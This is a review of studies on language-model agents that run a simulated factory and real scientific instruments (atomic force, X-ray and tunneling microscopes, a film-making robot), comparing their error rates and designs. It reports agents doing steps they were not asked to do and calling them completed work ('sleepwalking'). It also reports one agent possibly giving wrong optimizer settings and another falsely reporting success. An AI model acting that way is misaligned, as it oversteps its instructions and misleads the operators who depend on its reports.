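Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found the same weakness in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. They gave groups of agents problems in which each agent held facts that the others lacked. The groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent that had all the facts. The agents could use a fact once another agent mentioned it, but they rarely tried to find out what the others knew. The factory's peers were somewhat better off because the software attached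 the current state of the factory to every message, but they had no shared record of what the others had already tried. Köhle and colleagues suggest giving them a shared memory or a channel that reaches everyone. They also point out that a factory built around one central conveyor puts peers at a disadvantage.

### What the averages hide

The orchestrator solved 87 percent of its runs across all nine tasks, and the peers and the single agent each solved 93 percent. Six of the tasks had no hidden fault, and the agents solved almost every run of those. The three tasks with hidden faults matter most, as in Stuttgart. On these, the orchestrator solved 19 of 30 runs (about 63 percent), and the peers and the single agent each solved 24 of 30 (80 percent).

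Even the 80 percent is misleading, since no arrangement is 80 percent reliable on every fault. Each one had a fault that it failed to solve in at least half of its runs. The single agent, for example, always dealt with a bad assembly module but usually failed on a bad conveyor. If the group had included two conveyor faults and one assembly fault, instead of the reverse, the orchestrator would probably have come first. An engineer choosing between the arrangements would therefore need to know which parts of the plant tend to break.

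The table also covers only ten runs per task, so a single run changes a result by ten percentage points. The difference between 50 and 40 percent on task 9 could easily be luck, but the difference between 100 and 40 percent is much harder to explain that way.

The choice of faults favors agents that keep trying. All three faults are permanent, and each has a workaround. No task has a fault for which the right response is to stop and call a technician, as it was for the stuck conveyor in Stuttgart's test case 21. An agent that stopped and asked for help on task 9 would have failed to deliver the order, which would have counted the same as an endless loop.

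### Taking away the tracked state

The group also ran all nine tasks without the tracked state in the prompt. They did this only with the single agent, because the other agents each see too little to work out the factory's state from their own actions. The overall solve rate fell from 93 to 88 percent. It fell from 40 to 20 percent on task 9, and from 100 to 90 percent on tasks 7 and 8.

This is a difference of about five runs in 90. Four of them are in the fault tasks, and the overall figure implies one more failure elsewhere. Köhle and colleagues call state injection critical for reliable fault diagnosis. Five runs are too few to support that claim, but their explanation is plausible. If a plate isn't where the agent expects it, either the belt has failed or the agent has lost track of its own moves, and an agent that has to track the state itself can't easily tell which.

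The benefit probably varies with the task. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a perfect summary of the state in three simple games. The summary helped a great deal when the agent had to search a branching tree and return to earlier branches, but hardly at all when it had to cross a grid.

The contents of the record also matter. McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, asked 12 models to find the fault in a simulated espresso machine. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on its first guess 61 percent of the time. Three open-weight models often used up all ten turns, even though there were only nine possible faults, so an agent that never repeated a guess would have finished in time. When the researchers added a list of the diagnoses already tried and those still left, fewer than 8 percent of these models' attempts ran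 out of turns. The factory's tracker recorded inspection results but kept no such list. Adding a line to the prompt to show that the first assembly module had produced ten rejected plates in a row might have been enough to get the orchestrator out of its loop.

A newer model might not solve the problem. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on software tools that sometimes returned wrong but normal-looking results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of the tasks when the tools worked and about 6 percent when they failed in this way. A prompt warning that tools might fail raised the completion rate with faulty tools to between 25 and 28 percent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, November 2026) reported that three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers 70 percent of the time when a database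 silently ignored part of a query.

Gemma 4 is a smaller model than these, but it recovered from most of the factory's faults, probably because the factory gave it a second source of evidence. An inspection station rejected the plate, or the tracker showed it in the wrong place. An agent that receives only a false number from a database has much less evidence to work with. The results therefore reflect the factory's sensors as much as the model, and recovery could be much worse on a real line with fewer sensors.

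### The cost of trying again

Task 7 uses the same order as task 2, so comparing them shows how much extra work a hidden fault can cause. On task 2, the orchestrator needed 18 calls, 70 seconds and 44,000 tokens. On task 7, it made between 258 and 292 calls and used about 2 million tokens in 17 and a half minutes. It isn't clear which runs the task 7 figures describe. The text gives the time and tokens as averages for the failed runs, but the results table counts calls only for solved runs, and the group says that its averages cover only successful runs.

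The worst loop would have cost about 26 cents in tokens at a cloud provider's prices. On a real line, the lost time and the wear on the machines would matter more. Assembling a plate, rejecting it and stripping it again takes about 20 calls, judging by the minimum for task 5. At that rate, the orchestrator went through roughly a dozen plates, all made with blocks from the same bad supply.

The single agent's loops were shorter but used more tokens per step. On task 9 it averaged about 1.07 million tokens over at most 88 calls, because the software sends the model the prompt, the factory's state and the conversation so far with each call. This input made up 92 to 98 percent of the tokens across all the arrangements.

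Averaged over all nine tasks, the single agent was the fastest, at 163 seconds, and the peers were the slowest, at 353 seconds. But the peers used the fewest tokens, because each needed only a short prompt. Part of their delay came from running several agents on one graphics card, so they might be faster on other hardware.

### Writing the program in advance

Köhle and colleagues haven't tested their agents on the physical line, where they would also have to cope with noisy sensors and network delays. They suggest that instead of controlling the line live, the agents could write programs to be tested in the simulation and approved by an engineer.

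This would suit the first six tasks very well. A failed attempt in the simulation costs a few cents at most, and the engineer sees only a sequence that has worked. But it wouldn't help with an unexpected fault. In task 9, a fixed program would send every plate clockwise, and the broken belt would report success every time.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, keep using the model while the plant is running. When a fault occurs, their agents plan a correction, and a digital twin simulates it before the plant carries it out. They report safe recoveries on a mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor. This can work on a silent fault only if something detects the fault first and the twin includes it. If the twin still simulated the belt as working, the clockwise route would pass the check again.

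## An atomic force microscope run by agents

Unlike the agents in the simulated factory, the language models in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) controlled a real microscope. The team, led from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, wrote 100 tasks to measure how well the models ran it.

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by touch. A sharp tip at the end of a small flexible arm, the cantilever, moves across the sample line by line. Bumps on the surface bend the arm, a detector measures the bending, and a feedback loop raises or lowers the tip to keep the force steady. The record of these movements becomes the image. The operator has to choose a cantilever, set three feedback gains, bring the tip down to the surface, scan, and process the result. The tip doesn't follow the surface properly if the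 gains are too low, and gains that are too high add electrical noise to the image. Doing the steps in the wrong order can damage the equipment or spoil the data. A single request often requires knowledge of the instrument, careful sequencing and image analysis.

### AILA

The team named its system AILA, short for Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant. Each request goes to a planner, a language model that either passes it to one of two specialist agents or ends the session. The AFM Handler operates the microscope, and the Data Handler works on the images. An agent starts its message with NEED HELP when it needs the other agent, and writes FINAL ANSWER when the job is done. The software uses these words to decide where the message goes next.

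The AFM Handler has two tools. One searches short Python scripts that the team prepared from the microscope's documentation, each for one operation, such as starting a scan. The other runs any Python code the agent gives it, which controls the microscope through the manufacturer's programming interface. Under its prompt, the agent must adapt the retrieved scripts rather than write new code, because new code might damage the instrument.

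If a script crashes, the tool returns the error message, and the agent can correct the script and try again, up to 20 times. If the script finishes, the tool returns "code executed successfully". This message shows that Python reached the end of the script, so the plan was executable, but it doesn't show where the tip went.

The Data Handler can calculate friction and roughness with fixed formulas, write its own code for other analyses, or start a program that tunes the feedback gains. The models in these experiments worked only with text, so a segmentation tool outlined the features in an image and gave the model a numbered list of boxes.

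### A hundred tasks

Mandal and colleagues called their set of tasks AFMBench. They classified 56 tasks as basic, such as withdrawing the tip from the surface, and 44 as advanced, such as capturing an image with specified gain settings and finding its highest point. Most tasks (69) need more than one tool, but only 17 need both agents.

By the paper's count, only 66 tasks use the AFM Handler, although it presents the benchmark as a test on physical hardware rather than in simulation. Most of the other tasks concern saved image files, so a model can fail many of them without using the microscope.

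The team ran each task three times with each of four models, all from 2024 or earlier, at a sampling temperature of zero. A correct attempt scored one point, and a partly correct attempt scored half a point. Researchers checked the results in the microscope's software and in the logs. The table's average scores for Claude and Llama come from the preprint, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), which includes the supplementary data.

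| Model | Average score (%) | Wrong attempts (%) | Most common error (% of all attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 29.0 | Faulty code (21.7) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7 | 51.6 | Wrong agent (28.3) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.3 | 60.6 | Faulty code (32.0) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.8 | 66.6 | Faulty code (32.0) |

GPT-4o's score and error rate don't add up to 100 because partly correct attempts earned half a point. The two figures imply that about 59 percent of its attempts were fully correct and another 12 percent were partly correct.

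Half of the tasks need only the documentation, typically to change a setting or start an operation. GPT-4o scored 88.3 percent on these, Claude 85.3 and GPT-3.5 63.7. Scores were much lower on the other tasks, with GPT-4o getting 56.7 percent on pure calculation and 33.3 percent on pure image analysis. GPT-4o got 36.7 percent on tasks that combined documentation with calculation and 23.3 percent on those that combined documentation with image analysis. GPT-3.5 scored 3.3 percent on calculation and zero on the combined tasks. Llama did better than GPT-3.5 on documentation, calculation and image analysis separately, but also failed the combined tasks.

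The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If GPT-4o scored 88.3 percent on half the benchmark and 65 percent overall, it averaged only about 42 percent on the other half. A laboratory would get much better results than the overall score if it wanted an agent to change settings on request, and worse results if it wanted finished measurements.

### Four kinds of error

The team sorted wrong attempts into four categories. For GPT-4o, 21.7 percent of all attempts failed because of faulty code, 5.7 percent because the agent didn't keep to the instructions, 1.3 percent because the planner chose the wrong agent, and 0.3 percent, a single attempt, because an agent chose the wrong tool. (The preprint gives 15 percent for instructions, which doesn't fit its own total.)

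The logs in the preprint include an example of each:

- **Code.** A user asked for a proportional gain of 100. The script failed because it referred to the microscope program without first connecting to it, although every script in the collection begins with the lines that make the connection.
- **Agent.** A user asked Claude to open a saved image, count the squares in it and save a copy. The planner sent this to the AFM Handler, which searched the microscope's documentation for a way to open the file.
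- **Tool.** GPT-4o had opened a saved file and then called the image optimizer, whose job is to tune the feedback gains for a live scan.
- **Instructions.** A user asked for a different cantilever setting and got a scan as well.

The software can catch some of these errors more easily than others. Python reports a missing connection, and the agent can try again. Choosing the wrong agent or tool may still produce a normal-looking reply. The unrequested scan produced no error because every script ran.

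The percentages also depend on the order of the checks. Evaluators looked first at the choice of agent, then at the tool, and then at the code. They never counted an attempt that went to the wrong agent as a coding failure, so Claude might have made more coding errors if its planner had chosen the right agent more often.

### Sleepwalking

In the cantilever case, the agent was asked to change the setting to a model called Dyn190Al. It ran a script to do so, then looked up how to bring the tip to the surface and did that, and then looked up how to scan and started a scan. In its last message, it reported all three actions as completed work. Mandal and colleagues attribute the run to GPT-4o and call this kind of behavior "sleepwalking", in which an agent carries out unrequested steps, perhaps because they usually follow the requested one. They also saw it in other models. Körner, in *The autonomous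 microscope*, an article from the University of Jena, gives the example of an agent that takes images when the user wanted only a calibration.

Lowering the tip is one of the microscope's riskier operations, and someone who asks only for a new cantilever setting may not have the sample or the other settings ready for it. The evaluators therefore marked any attempt with extra steps as incorrect, even if the requested part was right. This is stricter than checking only the final state.

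The team suggests that the agents act from memory instead of following the instruction, but the prompt may be a more ordinary cause. It gives the AFM Handler a recipe for capturing an image: set the parameters, approach the tip "if directed to do so", and scan. Changing the cantilever looks like the first step, so the agent may have continued down the list and ignored the condition in the second. A run without the recipe would help to tell which explanation is right, but the team doesn't report one.

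Instruction errors occurred in 5.7 percent of GPT-4o's attempts, or about 17 out of 300. If the category includes other lapses, this rate is an upper limit for sleepwalking. The rate isn't negligible for an instrument that handles hundreds of requests.

AILA's safeguards wouldn't have prevented the unrequested scan, because approaching the surface and scanning count as general operations, which the agent needs for its normal work. The team withheld the documentation for operations that could seriously damage the instrument, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, and reserved these for trained people. The prompts also forbid installing software, and AILA refused when a user asked it to install Python libraries. But the agent could still disobey a prompt or use a function whose documentation was withheld. The team considered requiring human approval for risky actions but decided against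 it because waiting would slow the experiments.

### Two agents and five prompts

Mandal and colleagues conclude that several agents significantly outperform one. To test this, they gave all the tools directly to a single agent and ran ten of the tasks three times each. GPT-4o scored 58 percent alone and 70 percent with the two specialists, while the other models' scores hardly changed. The 12-point gap amounts to fewer than four of the 30 attempts, so it could well be due to chance.

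Other results, however, give little reason to expect that adding agents will help in general. In a later study, *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) compared systems of one, two and three agents on an X-ray microscope made by their employer, Zeiss. On 15 shared tests with five models, one-agent and two-agent systems passed at similar rates, but the single agents used up to 10,000 fewer tokens per test. A third agent brought no consistent gain. The two-agent systems also exceeded their limits on time or number of calls more often. Johnson and Abshire connect this with the behavior at the Delhi microscope, where agents carried on after the task was effectively finished. In the simulated factory, the best arrangement depended on which machine was faulty.

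The Delhi group also warns that small changes of wording can ruin an experiment. They gave GPT-4o five versions of a request to measure friction at a series of increasing forces. A detailed version and a step-by-step version both led to a complete experiment, while a concise version led to the wrong one. Removing the mention of NEED HELP and FINAL ANSWER from the detailed version, or putting those phrases in lower case, led to only a partly completed experiment.

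Capital letters could decide whether an experiment finished, probably in large part because of the software around the model. The software uses these exact capitalized phrases to pass work between agents, so an agent that copied the lower-case version from the request may have sent a signal that the program didn't recognize. The concise version also differed in content, because it asked for steps of 0.4 volts between 0.2 and 1.2 volts, which don't land on 1.2. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the interface is fragile than that the model is. Measuring sensitivity to wording properly takes many paraphrases of the same request.

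### Knowing the field and running the instrument

Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently beat the other models on earlier question-and-answer tests in materials science, but it scored about 19 points lower than GPT-4o on AFMBench. Mandal and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge of a field doesn't predict whether it can work in that field's laboratories.

The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is narrower than it sounds. On tasks that needed only the documentation, Claude came within three points of GPT-4o. Nearly all of its score came from these tasks, because it kept sending image analysis to the agent that runs the microscope. That mistake accounted for more than half of its wrong attempts. Claude lacked the ability to assign work within this particular system, which question-and-answer tests don't measure and a clearer prompt might have supplied. The planner's prompt, as printed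 in the preprint, has a slot for team members' names but no other text about who does what.

To check whether their software was causing the poor results, the group repeated ten tasks with Claude connected through MCP, an open standard for linking models to tools. Claude scored 37 percent, compared with 43 percent in the original setup. The group takes this as proof that the weakness is in the model. But the repeat used the same prompts and functions, so it rules out only the connecting software, and the prompts could still be a cause.

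*SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a recent set of PhD-level questions with images on scanning probe microscopy, the family of techniques that includes atomic force microscopy. A model needs this knowledge to choose sensible settings, but a good score wouldn't show that the model stops when the job is done.

### Five demonstrations

The benchmark tasks are mostly short, so the team also ran five experiments to show what AILA could do on longer work. An earlier abstract, *Automated Atomic Force Microscopy Using Large Language Models*, described two.

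For the calibration, AILA had to find good feedback gains on a standard grid. It started the image optimizer, which scans with several settings, keeps the better ones and varies them. The similarity between forward and backward scans of the same lines rose from 0.39–0.77 at the start to above 0.81 after 15 rounds of three images, where 1 is a perfect match. The job took less than 19 minutes. The agent made one tool call and a conventional algorithm did the tuning, so the test shows only that the agent can pick the right program and start it.

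On graphite, the aim was to make steps in the atomic layers visible. AILA rightly chose to correct distortions in the baseline first, which the team describes as an autonomous decision. But the user's request said that the features were very small, and the agent's prompt said to turn on the correction for very small features, so the agent only had to match the request to the prompt. More worryingly, the run's log shows that the optimizer returned a proportional gain of 177 and an integral gain of 8,338, but the agent told the user they were 209 and 6,623. The printed log is abridged, so this may be an editing slip. If it isn't, the agent reported settings that the optimizer hadn't chosen.

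The friction experiment took more steps than either of these, 39 in about five and a half minutes. AILA took an image at each of six force settings, calculated the average friction each time and plotted the results, which showed friction rising with force. This is good evidence that an agent can alternate between controlling the instrument and analyzing data without losing track of the task, at least when the request spells out each step. The logged request was the detailed version that had succeeded in the comparison of wordings.

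The last two demonstrations concern interpretation. On a silicon wafer, AILA found the largest flake of graphene in an area the user specified and estimated its number of atomic layers from its height. On glass, it inferred from the profile of a dent that a Vickers indenter, which has a pyramid-shaped tip, had probably made it. Its conclusions were similar to those of human experts.

All five experiments show that a task can be done. The team doesn't report how many attempts each one took, so the results can't be combined with the benchmark to give a success rate for real experiments.

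### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published AFMBench results for 2026 models, and GPT-4o's 65 percent is now out of date. Several related tests give an idea of what has changed.

In *LabOSBench*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) had models operate simulated instruments by clicking through the instruments' screens. On the 14 subtasks for a scanning probe microscope, GPT-5.5 succeeded 79 percent of the time and people 86 percent. Each subtask began with all earlier steps completed correctly, so mistakes couldn't carry over from one subtask to the next. According to Zou and colleagues, agents still struggle with complete workflows and with adjustments that depend on instrument feedback.

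Tests on the X-ray microscope at Zeiss showed a similar split on real equipment. Across 105 configurations and 1,949 test runs, nearly every working configuration passed the single-action tests, while most failed several of the long workflows. Johnson and Abshire also used a statistical model trained on the runs to predict how a new configuration would do. It predicted results fairly well on familiar tests but did little better than chance on tests it hadn't seen. If that holds for other instruments, an AFMBench score measures how an agent does on those 100 tasks but is little help in predicting how it will do on a new experiment.

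One response is to give the model less to do. In *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*, Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) ran a type of atomic force microscope that measures how a material responds to voltage. Agents decided what kind of spot to measure next and when to stop, while fixed algorithms chose the exact coordinates and moved the tip within set limits. The researchers divided the work this way because they consider language models unreliable with numbers and positions, and because the models can vary from run to run. Their repeated trials support this, since the agents kept proposing the same physical features to map but wrote different code for them each time. The system completed one experiment from a one-sentence instruction, which shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

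The most demanding test of recent models is on a scanning tunneling microscope, which measures a tiny current between tip and sample. Before the microscope can resolve atoms, an operator has to reshape the tip by tapping it on the surface or applying voltage pulses, and any attempt may make the tip worse. Cheng, Xu and colleagues gave this job to agents that a human expert had first coached, in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (July 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol prepared a deliberately spoiled tip in 71 minutes without help. Claude Opus 5 did the same with another tip in 116 minutes, despite a jam in the motor that moves the tip to new areas, which the agent was told about in the prompt. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini received the same prompt and failed. An expert confirmed both successes from the images. One run per model is too few to estimate a success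 rate, but the task was more open-ended than any that agents attempted in the Delhi experiments.

The agent had more trouble with faults it hadn't been told about. When the researchers installed a bent tip without telling it, the agent first reported success, which the operator rejected. It later tried everything available and stopped, but never worked out that the tip was bent. The human operator couldn't get a good image with that tip either. When the motor first jammed, the agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto glue, and ordered longer moves. It recognized only later that the number of steps it had ordered didn't show how far the tip had moved. This resembles the case of the conveyor in the simulated factory that reported moves it hadn't made, except that the factory's software supplied the plate's true position. After the operator explained the jam and raised the motor's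 voltage, the agent ordered another 6,000 steps, and the tip moved about 6.5 nanometers.

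## Free code against fixed tools at scientific instruments

A model that uses free code writes a new control program for each request, while one limited to fixed tools can only choose among functions that people have already tested and fill in their arguments. The Delhi team's microscope agent was between these two designs. The team told it to adapt tested scripts and not to write new code, but the tool that ran the scripts accepted any Python.

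A model that writes free code can attempt any operation the instrument can perform, including unwanted ones. Fixed tools allow fewer operations, but the same call on the same data always follows the same procedure. Nobody appears to have run both designs on one instrument, so the evidence for each comes from different laboratories.

### An X-ray beam and a film-making robot

In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025) tested free code on two instruments at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. One was an X-ray nanoprobe, which scans a very narrow beam across a sample. Radiation keeps people out of the room, so operators already run the nanoprobe remotely with Python commands. The other was a robot arm that makes polymer films. It carries vials of liquid and small plates, called substrates, to a station where a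 blade spreads the liquid into a thin layer.

One agent wrote the code and another reviewed it. An administrator agent asked a person for approval and then ran the program. Other agents read images and scientific papers.

The model that wrote code for the nanoprobe received the beamline's existing functions, so its programs mostly called tested code. For the robot, the team withheld the usual high-level routines and supplied only basic commands and a map of the racks. The robot experiment therefore tests free code more directly.

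Each model attempted every task four times, three times with identical wording and once with a reworded request. The three nanoprobe tasks were to scan a square area, move the beam to a particle in an image, and compare two images to find a bright particle away from any cluster. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 100 percent on all three. GPT-4o averaged 67, 100 and 50 percent, in that order, and Claude 3.5 averaged 42, 50 and 25 percent.

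Fixed tools wouldn't have prevented many of these errors. In the two-image task, GPT-4o called the right function but sent the beam to the wrong particle. Claude twice found the right particle but then called movr, which moves the beam by a given distance, instead of mov, which moves it to a given position. Both are valid functions that accept the same numbers, so a fixed set of tools that included both would have allowed the mistake. When the request was only to move the beam, Claude also started a scan in all four attempts, much like the "sleepwalking" agents in Delhi, which went beyond their instructions.

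The robot's tasks were to put a vial in a clamp (8 steps), put a substrate on the coating station (10 steps), and make a complete film (25 steps), using the temperature and speed recommended in a paper. The table gives the average share of steps that each program would complete before its first serious mistake, without and with human feedback. The figures come from the supplement by Vriza and colleagues.

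| Model | Vial, without | Vial, with | Substrate, without | Substrate, with | Film, without | Film, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 100 | 57.5 | 100 | 24 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 77.5 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 | 50 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 35 | 100 |
| o3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 |

These percentages overstate how well the programs work, because a program that completes 68 percent of the steps doesn't make a film. Without feedback, none of the 16 attempts to make the film would have succeeded. The evaluators' comments, such as "will stop in step 5", suggest that they scored at least some programs by reading them rather than running them.

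Several mistakes were steps done in the wrong order. GPT-4o-mini opened the gripper before closing the clamp, which left nothing holding the vial. In the film task, o3 tried to uncap a vial that nothing was holding. A tested "load vial" function would have contained the right order, but with a driver that only reads and writes values, the model would still have to arrange the steps.

### Why o3 failed the easiest task

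On the vial task, o3 scored zero because it called functions that don't exist. The reviewing agent was told to allow only approved functions, but it let the invented calls through in all four programs. A short program that checked every function name against a list would have caught the mistake each time. The reviewing agent may have helped on the nanoprobe, where GPT-4o-mini invented a function in all three attempts without a review but not in the one attempt with a review.

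In the film task, o3 was the only model to identify all 25 steps without help. Vriza and colleagues describe it as good at abstract reasoning but prone to over-complicating simple routines, and they did not test why. A likely reason is that planning a job and knowing a robot's exact commands are different abilities. Moving a vial takes hardly any planning, so the score depends mostly on knowing the commands. Making a film requires a long plan, but o3 had already identified the steps, and a person could correct the commands and the order it got wrong.

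This can't be the whole explanation, since o3 placed the substrate perfectly without help, using the same kind of commands. The zero result may also be less informative than it looks, because three of the four attempts used the same prompt and the team set the temperature to zero, so those three may be the same bad program repeated.

The main text and the supplement give different results for the film task. According to the main text, o3 outperformed the other models after receiving feedback. In the supplement's tables, o3 led only before feedback, and afterwards o3, GPT-4o and Claude all reached 100 percent. The tables are more reliable because they list every attempt separately.

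### Corrections that stay in memory

When a person corrected an agent, a background agent decided whether the advice was worth keeping. If so, it rewrote the advice as a question and answer and saved it in a database. The software skipped new entries that were too similar to old ones. For each new request, it searched the database for entries with a similar meaning and added them to the prompt, leaving the models themselves unchanged.

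On the robot, this took GPT-4o from completing a third of the film procedure to completing all of it in every attempt. GPT-4o-mini still stopped after 16 of the 25 steps, so a model also has to be able to use what it retrieves. On the nanoprobe, corrections fixed many function calls but helped less with reading images, and Claude stayed at 25 percent on the two-image task.

Vriza and colleagues conclude that agents with a memory can generalize workflows they have learned. But the attempts with and without feedback used the same tasks, so the database probably held something close to the answer. The fine-tuning scores in Stuttgart had the same problem. The reworded request shows that a correction still works when the wording changes, but a film with a different polymer or an extra washing step would have been a better test of generalization.

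Some of the saved entries also contain mistakes. One program for moving a substrate to the coating station never switches off the gripper's vacuum, so the gripper doesn't release the substrate. A separate entry supplies the missing step, and a later run has to retrieve both entries. Another entry, for the nanoprobe, describes a scan from 0 to 100 micrometers as correct, although the beam can only move between −50 and 50. The scan function measures coordinates from the beam's current position by default, so this program works only if the beam starts in one corner of its range.

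An agent that follows such an entry will repeat the mistake, even in new code. The filter at Argonne checked whether an entry was new and seemed important, but not whether it was right. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a system for scientific software, is stricter and saves a repair only if it works again on the original task and also improves the program on independent tasks.

### One researcher's workflow as a tool

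In *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach, which they call typed mediation. The model chooses a function and its arguments, and the function carries out one researcher's procedure. Their main example analyzes measurements an instrument has already made, so it tests the design without the risk of moving hardware.

The measurements are photoluminescence spectra, which record the light a material gives off when a laser excites it. A doctoral student measured each sample at 21 laser powers, then processed 21 workbooks by hand, which took about two weeks. The team first built a tool to merge the workbooks. Then, over two sessions, they asked the student thirty questions about the analysis.

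Seven of the answers contradicted what the developers had built. The student fitted each peak with a Voigt curve, which suits noisy spectra better than the developers' simple Lorentzian curve, measured brightness as the height of the peak instead of the area under it, and kept outliers that the developers had discarded. None of these choices was written down, and a wrong guess about any of them can change the result.

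The finished tool has 22 functions and takes minutes to run. Its main result matched the student's to within 0.02. It differs slightly from the student's analysis because the student accepted fits with a quality score of about 0.90 and the developers set the limit at 0.85. It runs on the student's workstation, where the licensed software can open the files.

Adamidis and colleagues write the result as R = T(D, x), where T is the tool, D is the data and x is the arguments the model chooses. The same data and arguments give the same result, so the model can cause variation only through x.

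### Four runs of the same analysis

To compare this with free code, the team gave the same data and plain request to their own platform and to three commercial assistants, which wrote their own analysis code. Each system ran four times. The exponent in the table describes how quickly the light brightens as laser power rises. At an exponent of 1, doubling the power doubles the brightness.

| System | Valid runs | Exponent | Largest variation in peak brightness | Average time |
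|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tool | 4 of 4 | 1.025 | under 0.01% | 34 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.899–1.000 | 54.8% | 4 min 21 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 4 | 1.001–1.025 | 30.1% | 5 min 15 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | about 0.24 | not applicable | 1 min 50 s |

GPT-5.5 found one peak in the first run and two in the others, and it varied how it subtracted the background. Claude always found one peak but used a different fitting window each time. Gemini skipped a necessary unit conversion every time and fitted the wrong part of the spectrum.

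Four runs on one dataset is a small test, but a larger study found something similar. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models attempt a data analysis 480 times in total, with ten runs for each combination of model, prompting strategy and temperature. The results varied considerably even when all the settings were the same.

The comparison in Crete was uneven. The typed tool contained the answers to thirty interview questions, while the commercial assistants received an ordinary request and had to guess some of what the student wanted, which caused some of their variation. The team could have put the interview answers in the prompt, or saved the code from one good run and reused it. Saved code, even if a model generated it, would have returned nearly the same numbers each time because the procedure would no longer be rewritten for each run. Adamidis and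 colleagues claim only that free code wasn't reproducible in this test.

The test also doesn't support the paper's title. The team doesn't identify the model that drove the typed tool or try several models with it, so the results can't show how much the choice of model matters. They do cite *ChatSpatial*, a system with fixed tools for mapping gene activity in tissue, where three models chose the same tools every time, even at the most random setting. But a model can choose the right tool and still use it incorrectly, as GPT-4o did in Argonne's two-image task when it chose the right function but the wrong coordinates.

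*Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes a system that gives language models 30 typed tools for operating an electron microscope. The software checks every argument before it reaches the instrument, so it rejects a request to tilt the stage by 95 degrees because the limit is 80. In trials on a simulated microscope, all 120 tests that involved no language model passed every time. Of the 15 tests in which a model made the calls, between 12 and 15 passed, depending on the run. dos Reis and Dravid avoid calling these checks "safety" because a tilt of 70 degrees can be within the limit and still be wrong for the sample.

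### Wrong in the same way every time

Gemini's result was repeatable but wrong, with an exponent close to 0.24 in every run. Claude's exponents were close to the reference value, and the table lists all its runs as valid, but in most of them it had analyzed the wrong peak. Someone who checked only the final number would have missed this error.

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, measured how consistently models repeat an answer separately from how well that answer matches standard statistical software. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 picked genes from a fixed table of statistics, ten times for each prompt. When asked for the top 20 borderline genes, each model gave the same list all ten times. Gemini's list matched the software's list. GPT-5.2's overlap with the software's list was only 0.14 (the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either), and Claude's list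 shared no genes with it.

Gemini's perfect score also depended on the prompt. When one request put more weight on statistical significance and a similar one put more weight on effect size, the two resulting lists had an overlap of 0.08. A laboratory that tested repeatability with a single wording would have missed this difference.

The risk with a fixed tool is that it contains a mistake. If the team in Crete had skipped the interview, their tool would have given every user the same wrong numbers, and the perfect agreement between runs would have made those numbers look trustworthy. When free code gives a different answer each time, users can at least see that something is uncertain.

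The team checks the tool on real data until its results match the researcher's. This catches the developers' mistakes but not the researcher's own, which the tool would reproduce. The team also fitted the same data with a different method and got an exponent of 1.036, which agrees with the tool's 1.025 within the margin of error. A fixed tool also lets developers correct a mistake once for all users. If the laboratory records which version of the tool produced each result, it can find which results to redo.

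*El Agente Gráfico* (2026) distinguishes a workflow's form, which software can check against a schema, from its scientific validity, which people have to judge from evidence and knowledge of the field.

### Tasks that nobody foresaw

The most serious objection to fixed tools is that somebody has to think of each one in advance, and a researcher who is still working out a procedure can't yet turn it into a tool. Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, favor fixed tools but concede that frontier research may lack them where it most needs flexibility.

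In *WetRobo* (2026), a coding agent controlled robots in two biology laboratories, writing new code as it went and adding software to locate objects in images and check for collisions. It succeeded at a task involving caps in both laboratories, while a vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations from the first laboratory failed in the second. A fixed set of tools designed for the first laboratory might well have failed in the second too. However, the study covers few tasks and doesn't test long procedures, where the Argonne programs had the most trouble.

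Strickland and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the problem. Users can adapt existing workflows by swapping one step for another. A model can draft new tools, which must pass the same automatic checks as any other. A laboratory can keep less trusted tools in a separate tier with its own review rules. One industrial materials scientist they interviewed estimated that about three quarters of formulation work consists of small variations on known components, and fixed tools could handle much of that.

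They also want software to check a whole workflow before any of it runs, because a sequence can be wrong even when each call in it is valid on its own. Such a check could have stopped o3 from uncapping a loose vial, if somebody had recorded that uncapping requires a closed clamp. The team hasn't yet measured how a working version performs. Most of its members work for Intellegens, which sells software to industrial laboratories.

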